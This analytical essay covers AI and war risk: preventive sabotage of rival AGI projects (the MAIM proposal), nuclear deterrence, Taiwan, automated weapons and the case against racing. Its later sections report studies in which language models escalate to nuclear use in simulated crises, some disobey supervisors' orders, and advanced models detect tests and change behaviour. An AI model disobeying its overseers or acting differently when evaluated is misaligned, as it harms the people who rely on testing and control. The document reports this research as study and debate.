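| The expected shift in power | The rival's AI will soon give it a large and lasting military lead | AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, so there is time to catch up |
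| How well an attack would work | The rival depends on a few data centers | The rival could resume the work elsewhere within months |
| What an attack would cost | Nobody could trace the sabotage | The rival could respond with nuclear weapons |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | The rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | The rival will leave others alone |

A rough calculation shows how the variables combine. Let $p$ be the chance, as a leader sees it, that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against her country. An attack has a chance $s$ of preventing this and a chance $r$ of causing a nuclear war. If domination would cost her country $L$ and nuclear war would cost it $N$, then an attack looks worthwhile when

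$$p\,s\,L > r\,N$$

In the table below, domination costs 100.

| The leader | $p$ | $s$ | $N$ | Highest risk of nuclear war she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AGI matters much | 5% | 50% | 300 | 0.8% |
| Expects AGI to decide everything | 80% | 50% | 300 | 13% |
| Expects the same, but thinks an attack would probably fail | 80% | 10% | 300 | 2.7% |
| Expects the same, but fears nuclear war more | 80% | 50% | 1,000 | 4% |

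The numbers are invented, and few leaders would reason this coldly. But the leaders in the first two rows could be looking at the same data centers and missiles, and the second would accept sixteen times as much risk because of her beliefs about AI.

### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely. They find an attack more likely if a country already has AGI and wants to remain the only one with it than if it fears that a rival will develop it first.

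This is plausible because a country that was behind would have to act on a forecast, risking war with a stronger opponent over a machine that didn't exist yet. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and could use it to find the rival's data centers and break into them. It might also expect less damage from retaliation if AGI had improved its defenses.

The closest historical comparison is evidence against such an attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it didn't attack to keep its monopoly. Some officials favored preventive war, but when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested one in 1950, the Truman administration disowned his speech. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had few bombs in the early years and the Soviet army could have responded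 by overrunning much of Western Europe. A country with AGI might also have less risky ways to hold a rival back than attacking it, such as secretly corrupting its training runs.

### What leaders believe

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Because the risk depends on what leaders expect, Clark points out that explaining powerful AI to policymakers could make them more willing to attack.

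Chinese leaders might have good reason to worry if they did believe in superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone developed it, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. But the size of the gap in capability matters more than who finishes first. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, reaching superintelligence a week later wouldn't be a disaster.

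RAND has also studied how people might reason in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants played senior American officials advising the president on what to do, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

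Participants had to decide how much to believe either claim. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and identified ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

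The exercises support the emphasis on beliefs, since participants given the same scenario recommended opposite policies depending on what they thought AGI would do. They are weaker evidence of what a president would choose, because the participants didn't have to live with the consequences.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so a government that knew this would see little point in trying.

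The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could still destroy the other after being hit. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so rivals could make the threat believable. Their steps of escalation would work roughly like this:

1. Spies find out what the rival is training and how far it has got.
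2. An insider or a hacker secretly corrupts the training run, so the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Cyberattacks disable the data center, for example by cutting its power or cooling.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy it.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. A post on the forum LessWrong, *on the rationality of deterring asi*, praised them for openly discussing it anyway.

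Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, discusses similar measures in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese AI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls bombing the final and most dangerous option. CNAS's summary is less aggressive than that headline. It recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* treated such talk as a threat, compared it to terrorism, and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons.

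Data centers have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether anyone would bomb data centers in the United States or China.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Unlike a nuclear power, which threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could fail to notice, a government under MAIM would have to act before anyone had attacked it, based on its own judgment of another country's research. Critics of MAIM include Wildeford and Delaney, in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work" (2025), and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND. Mazarr restated his objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and argued for mutual restraint instead of threats of preventive war.

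One problem is that a training run about to set off an intelligence explosion could look much like any other from outside, and a government that feared sabotage would hide it. Suppose one large training run in 20 is dangerous, and spies correctly judge 90% of both dangerous and safe runs. For every 1,000 runs, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Defenders of MAIM could reply that AI companies employ thousands of people, any of whom might talk, so no government could count on keeping a bid for dominance secret. The risk of a leak might deter governments from making such a bid, but it wouldn't reduce false alarms.

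Rivals would also need to agree on what would justify an attack. American planes could photograph Soviet missiles in Cuba, but AI improves gradually, so a rival could wait for a clear sign of danger until it was too late to act. Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in "Refining MAIM" (2025) that the plan needed changes before it could meet the conditions for deterrence. Nuclear powers have also lived with vague red lines, which can make a rival more cautious, but they work less well when the behavior they are meant to prevent looks like ordinary business.

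An attack might not set a rival back for long. Suppose a country's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and continues to grow at that rate after an attack. It would recover from losing half its computing power in about nine months, and from losing 90% in about two and a half years. The attacker might also miss a copy of the model, which could fit on a few drives. A nine-month delay could still matter a lot if it let the attacker catch up. But the attacker would probably have to strike again, and the victim would have time to move its computers underground or spread them out.

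Repeated sabotage would be hard to keep limited. A government that found hackers in its data centers might wonder whether they had also reached its nuclear command system. States have spied on and hacked each other for decades without going to war, as Hendrycks and colleagues can cite in their defense, but those operations rarely threatened to decide which state would dominate the world.

Root used a game model to find conditions under which rivals cooperate, but also found that they sabotage each other in the simplest version of the game and that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. MAIM therefore seems more convincing as a prediction that states will try sabotage than as a plan for keeping the peace.

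Fear of sabotage might also fail to stop the race. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the idea that deterrence will save anyone a "comforting delusion." He argues that if the winner takes everything, each country has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival does. His argument holds only if the winner does take everything, and nuclear weapons could prevent that.

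### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think tank and another guest told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI's effect on nuclear deterrence matters more for global security than any boost it gives to economies or conventional forces.

Fearon's 2025 chapter for Perry World House argues that nuclear deterrence would survive, because a country could escape it only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or by building a nearly perfect defense.

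A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. If the rival had 200 separate targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13%, and two would survive on average. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so even a superintelligence would struggle to know whether it had reached that figure. The rival could make the task harder by adding decoys.

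Hacking could change this calculation, because exploiting a single flaw in the rival's command system might disable every weapon at once. Fearon replies that nuclear systems are already partly cut off from outside networks, and that governments could isolate them further and protect essential messages with printed tables of random codes. Damage to a command system would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival repaired it.

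A perfect defense looks even harder. The rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably. If a general chose the route by tossing a coin, no AI could predict it beforehand. If missiles stopped working, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the country, as criminals do with drugs. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defenses. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, states could put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

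These arguments are strong if the AI has limits that people can understand. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that case. He thinks a useful discussion of policy has to rule out such unlimited powers. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to rule them out. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

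*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* raises a more specific challenge, arguing that an attacker with a large AI lead could move faster than the defender's countermeasures within two to five years. Fearon accepts that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organization. A country can build decoys quickly, but designing and building a new class of submarine can take more than a decade. The attacker would face similar delays because it would need to build sensors and missiles and train people to use them. Early warning would therefore help the defender a lot, while the attacker would benefit if its breakthrough stayed secret.

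Even if a disarming strike is impossible, fear of one could cause a war. Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, thinks stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. Brundage, in a third, warns that a state could feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent. Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely and sees more danger in an intense crisis, when each side may fear the other is about to strike. People would be safer if leaders on both sides knew and believed his argument.

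### When governments considered attacking nuclear programs

Israel took several of the steps on the MAIM list before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 1979 saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli agents, damaged parts of the reactor in France before the manufacturer shipped them. Iraq repaired the parts and continued the project. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed the reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little in response, though the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack.

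Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor may have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq's nuclear weapons effort had lacked direction before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined program. Inspectors learned how far that program had progressed only after the 1991 Gulf War. Others think the attack delayed Iraq's progress toward a bomb. Both could be true, since destroying the reactor could have delayed one route to a bomb while convincing Saddam to invest in another.

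The United States considered a similar attack on China. Burr and Richelson describe the debate in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000). In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy raised China's nuclear program with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against attacking alone without provocation. A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, had argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power less than people feared and that China could rebuild whatever the United States destroyed.

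American intelligence also had trouble following China's nuclear program. In August 1964 analysts thought China probably wouldn't test a bomb before the end of the year, but it tested one on October 16. Analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used uranium, so a strike on the plutonium plant would have missed the source of the fuel. Spies looking for an intelligence explosion would probably find it at least as hard to identify the right building.

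By 1969 China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border that spring, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union didn't attack, and China agreed to hold talks about the border. The threat may have helped persuade China to talk, which is some evidence that a threat to attack can be useful even if it isn't carried out.

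These cases suggest that governments are reluctant to launch preventive attacks on large countries. Both superpowers held back from attacking an opponent much weaker than the United States or China is today. But Johnson's planner thought a Chinese bomb would make only a limited difference, and a president who expected a rival's superintelligence to decide everything wouldn't have that reassurance.

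Nuclear weapons also change how a conflict works. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the other. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country that thought its survival depended on completing its AI program might accept a very high risk of nuclear war to protect it.

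For the same reason, an attack on a nuclear power's AI would probably start with small, deniable sabotage. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which had destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran soon replaced the machines and didn't start a war over the attack. Such sabotage is much more likely than bombing, but less likely to stop a determined rival for long.

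### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a government could try to slow a rival's AI by attacking there. China already claims the island, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

China might consider blockading Taiwan or attacking its chip factories less dangerous than bombing data centers in Texas. If American computing power were growing 2.5-fold a year and all of that growth depended on Taiwan, a year without new chips would leave the United States with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. But existing data centers would keep running, so cutting off new chips might do little to stop an intelligence explosion that had already begun. China would therefore gain most from acting early, when its leaders would have the least evidence that superintelligence was coming.

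Invading Taiwan to seize its chip factories would make less sense. The factories depend on foreign machines, software and spare parts, and would be easy to disable. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy them if China invaded. China also buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan for its phones, cars and factories, so losing that supply would damage its economy.

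This restraint is getting weaker on both sides. American export controls stop China from buying the best AI chips, so China would lose less if Taiwan stopped making them. The United States is encouraging Taiwanese companies to build factories in Arizona, which protects American chip supplies against a blockade of Taiwan but may reduce American reasons to defend the island. If China thought the new factories would soon make a blockade useless against American AI, it would have a reason to act before they were finished.

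AI could also affect how a war over Taiwan would go. Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an invasion. American missiles there are already vulnerable, though he thinks mobile launchers and submarines could make them much harder to destroy. He also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers once both sides have it, because an invader has to move in the open, where better sensors can find it. An invader of Taiwan would have to cross about 100 miles of sea.

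## Could AI advice or automation start a war by mistake?

A war in the Taiwan Strait could also begin without either government deciding to start one. Suppose a Chinese and an American patrol drone, each programmed to fire if it detects an attack, fly close together. One mistakes the other's sudden turn for an attack and fires. Nearby ships respond automatically, and sailors die before leaders in Washington and Beijing hear about it.

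Competition pushes armed forces toward such arrangements even if nobody wants them. For example, if a missile takes 90 seconds to reach a ship and the crew needs 30 seconds to launch the ship's defenses, the captain has a minute to decide whether the threat is real. If a rival buys missiles that fly three times as fast, she has no time to decide and has to let a computer fire. The rival now faces a ship that fires without human approval, which gives it a reason to automate too. Both sides are then better protected against a surprise attack, but neither has a person in place to catch a mistake.

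*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller think AI will soon contribute directly to such decisions, partly because states feel they have to keep up with their rivals. It could defend a country automatically or give its leaders predictions and recommendations. Early-warning systems fall between these two uses, because people still make the decision but the system reports whether an attack has begun.

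### Weapons that respond on their own

Erskine and Miller worry about unmanned submarines or aircraft that provoke each other, and about automated responses to cyberattacks. Ordinary warfare is already very fast. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). A large staff could still review each target, but an enemy that skipped the review would be faster.

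Financial markets show how automated systems can worsen each other's behavior. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped erase nearly $1 trillion from the value of American shares within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. Rival armies have no similar institution that can pause both sides. They also keep their systems secret from each other, so AI Frontiers expects the systems to interact for the first time in a real crisis.

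### Early warning

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with so few and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a missile warning and choose a response. AI Frontiers argues that new gliding missiles, which use AI to steer around sensors and defenses, cut this to less than ten minutes. That may overstate the change for countries whose satellites can detect the heat of a launch, though their leaders might not learn where the missile is going until late in its flight.

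AI could also give leaders more time. If it cut the time needed to check a warning from six minutes to one, a president with 15 minutes would have 14 left to think instead of nine. It might also learn to tell reflected sunlight from a missile launch. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on, and using the same model for different sensors could remove the safeguard of independent checks. If two independent systems each raise a false alarm one day in 1,000, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If both rely on the same AI model and share its flaws, both could raise a false alarm on the same day about once every three years.

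### Language models in a simulated crisis

Advisers may use a chatbot to summarize intelligence or draft options, and the leader they serve might never know, even though few leaders would ask a chatbot whether to launch missiles. Researchers have therefore tested what language models do when they play governments in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of five models. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 days and chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare, but the jumps in violence were hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later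 test of 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more capable models and found far more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns. Each model led a nuclear-armed country. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and separately chose an action, so they could bluff. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of going further than the player intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

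At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. (The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear threats and displays, which both sides made in 95% of games.)

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
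|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by accident |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear actions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a safety test without a deadline could have made it look much more cautious than it was.

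### Did the rules cause the escalation?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would have lost ground unless its opponent conceded more. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models didn't see these formulas, but they saw who was gaining ground. In one scenario, the instructions said that success required "decisive nuclear action."

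League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result by changing the game. AI players faced a border crisis between two nuclear powers and could write any move they liked. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes followed when League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and can't tell whether the freedom to set aims or the freedom to write moves made the difference. A few hundred runs of a single model could help separate the two effects.

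Another possible cause is the text the models were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, so that their threats are believed. Much less has been written about how to accept a defeat. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model trained on a lot of writing about threats might draw on it only when told to win.

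Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models separate questions instead of having them play a game. Each of the 76 crisis scenarios cast the model as an adviser to a real nuclear-armed country. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, but each recommended either using them or threatening to in between 8% and 23%.

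The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because one game involves many decisions. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the models, or the way a crisis builds over several turns.

The models' advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once wouldn't see this inconsistency. The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended nuclear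 strikes far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

### How people compare

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human experts play the same scenarios, so their results can't show whether AI is more dangerous than people. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave more than a hundred national security experts and several language models the same US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait, with no nuclear options. The models and experts agreed on many broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on the details of the scenario. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor guides to how particular people would act.

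This fits earlier results with simpler machines. When the US military replaced human players with computer models in early wargames, play became more "rational" but nuclear use became more common.

Panda and Reddie argue that researchers can learn a lot about AI models from games between them, but little about how human leaders would fight. Real leaders can call each other, stall, or quietly accept a loss, and they know that they and their families could die. League and Dawson agree that humans run today's governments, but expect people and AI to make future decisions together. If they are right, researchers need to know both what models recommend and how often people would follow those recommendations.

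AI recommendations may be fairly easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple, non-technical safeguards substantially reduced escalation in Rivera and colleagues' game. But a safeguard that works in one game may fail in an unfamiliar crisis, just as GPT-5.2 became less cautious when it faced a deadline.

### Trusting the machine over one's own judgment

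Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew could have held fire, but they accepted the identification and launched a missile that killed both men in the jet.

Horowitz and Kahn tested this tendency in "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified military aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with almost no experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this overtrust leveled off among those who knew the most.

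An official who knows a little about AI could therefore be more vulnerable than one who knows nothing about it. The participants were ordinary citizens who risked nothing by being wrong, so trained officers might do better. But officers in a real crisis would have less time to check the answer. Erskine and Miller add that fluent language can make a system seem to have thought carefully, and that leaders may be tempted to blame it for their decisions.

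People can also trust a machine too little. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes thought an aircraft was diving toward them, although the ship's computer system correctly showed it climbing. They shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. An AI adviser could have prevented this by persuading them to check the screen again.

### Why accidents seldom become wars

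According to AI Frontiers, governments are very unlikely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Political leaders rarely doubt their own judgment, and dictators are especially reluctant to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' greater concern is that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war themselves, by intensifying an arms race, confusing them or giving them less time. Leaders of nuclear powers have already reacted to fake images online, for example.

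The argument about launch decisions is convincing for countries that expect to have time to decide. But in the 1980s, the Soviet Union feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it built a partly automated system called Perimeter. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership fell silent, Perimeter could authorize a small crew in a bunker to launch. People still had the final say, but fear of responding too late had led a very centralized government to give up some control in advance.

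Military accidents, even deadly ones, have usually not led to war. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologized and called the attack a mistake, and the United States didn't retaliate. After the airliner disaster the following year, Iran accused the United States of acting deliberately but didn't go to war. The Stark attack also shows why navies automate their defenses. The ship carried an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, but the crew had left it on standby.

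The bargaining model would predict this restraint. A mistake doesn't make war any less destructive, so both governments still have good reason to settle. An accident caused by AI should usually end the same way, as long as people can stop the automated responses before the damage becomes too great.

An accident between the United States and China might be harder to resolve than the attack on the Stark. The United States leaned toward Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War, so it had a reason to accept Iraq's apology, and President Reagan had days to consider it. If a faulty American program disabled some of China's early-warning radars during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials could call within minutes to explain, but they would say the same thing if they were about to attack. Chinese leaders who already expected the United States to use superintelligence to disarm them would find the explanation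 much harder to believe.

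## Does a country become safer by racing?

A government that can't trust its rival's explanations may conclude that it can protect itself only by reaching AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a country as racing if beating others to AGI is the main aim of its AI policy. Such a country avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. A government that spends heavily on AI to improve its hospitals isn't racing in this sense, though a nervous rival might think it is.

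### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He compares it to the advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with far better technology needed only 100 hours of ground fighting to defeat one of the world's largest armies. If AI squeezed decades of military research into a few years, a small lead in AI could create a gap that large in military technology. He thinks China could still win the race, and he fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.

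He also thinks a lead would make AI safer, because the leader would have time to fix problems. A country a year ahead could stop for six months to fix a dangerous system and still be six months ahead, but a country only a month ahead would lose its lead. He thinks the United States could also use its lead to press other countries to accept international safety rules.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leading country is willing to use the extra time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. They also argue that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China wouldn't attack before the United States finished building superintelligence. They add that an American monopoly could help an American dictator.

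Racing might not produce much of a lead either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, partly because competitors can train their own models on the leader's outputs. Competitors can also steal the leader's model. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means holding off the best-equipped state hackers. If Chinese spies copied an American model a week after its completion, the United States would have gained a week's lead by racing, and both countries would have a more dangerous system sooner.

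Sarah Kreps also wants speed, but to shorten the uncertain period before AGI arrives. In the Perry World House collection, she compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI existed, she argues, governments could use it to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If both sides ran similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

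Her plan requires openness as well as speed. Each government would need to see its rival's test results, computing power and energy use, though not its code. She admits that a country that opened up while its rival stayed secretive could be at a disadvantage. This is the weakest part of her argument, because a race gives everyone a reason to hide their progress. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short whether or not anyone speeds up. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, so she gives little support to a race for dominance.

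### What speed costs

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, argues in the same collection that competition leads developers to cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. By 2025 companies typically gave outsiders a few days or weeks to test a new model before release, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change.

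Anthropic loosened its policy further in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Aschenbrenner could cite this as evidence that only a leader can be careful, but it supports Brundage equally well, because nobody has such a lead in a close race.

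Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing underestimate the danger because they focus on one kind of catastrophe, in which AI escapes human control. They list four others: someone deliberately misuses AI that works as intended, a rival starts a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions ends in collapse, or people gradually hand over power. If each of the five had an independent 4% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. If racing doubled each risk to 8%, the total would rise to 34%. Completely solving the alignment problem would eliminate the first risk but lower the total only to 28%.

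Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing AI would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers get half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. New laws and agreements between governments would take time however good the models were. Much safety research also tests whether a model is dangerous, which does little good if the developer feels unable to stop when it is.

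Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of racing. The United States could lose, since at most one side can win. The race could lead to war. And humans could lose control of AI, a risk that earlier arms races did not pose. Racing makes this last risk harder to judge because it leaves less time for testing. Advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behavior during them, so testers need more time to find out what a model would do after its release. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that leaders might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

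### Two small games

Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Each country gets 10 if it wins, 0 if it loses, 3 if both hold back, and −20 if there is a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone wins, and if both race, they are equally likely to win. The table compares a world in which racing is fairly dangerous with one in which it is very dangerous.

| Who races | Risk of catastrophe, first world | Expected value, first world | Risk of catastrophe, second world | Expected value, second world |
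|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 each | 40% | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5 each |
| One country (its own result) | 10% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 30% | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| One country (its rival's result) | 10% | 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 20 = −2 | 30% | 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 20 = −6 |
| Neither country | 2% | 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 20 = 2.54 each | 2% | 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 20 = 2.54 each |

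In the first world, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing brings a payoff of 7 instead of 2.54, and if the rival races, it brings 0 instead of −2. So both race and get 0, although each would have got 2.54 if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back wouldn't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

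In the second world, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since 2.54 is better than 1. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, since −5 is better than −6. So both countries may hold back or both may race, depending on what they expect of each other. A country does better by holding back if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that its rival will too.

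People who accept the same logic may therefore still disagree about racing because they estimate the risks and payoffs differently. With these payoffs, a country that knows its rival will hold back should race only if the risk of racing alone is below about 25%. The value of winning matters as much as the danger. If nuclear weapons kept the winner from dominating anyone, as Fearon expects, winning might be worth only 5. Racing alone in the first world would then be worth 2.5, slightly less than shared restraint.

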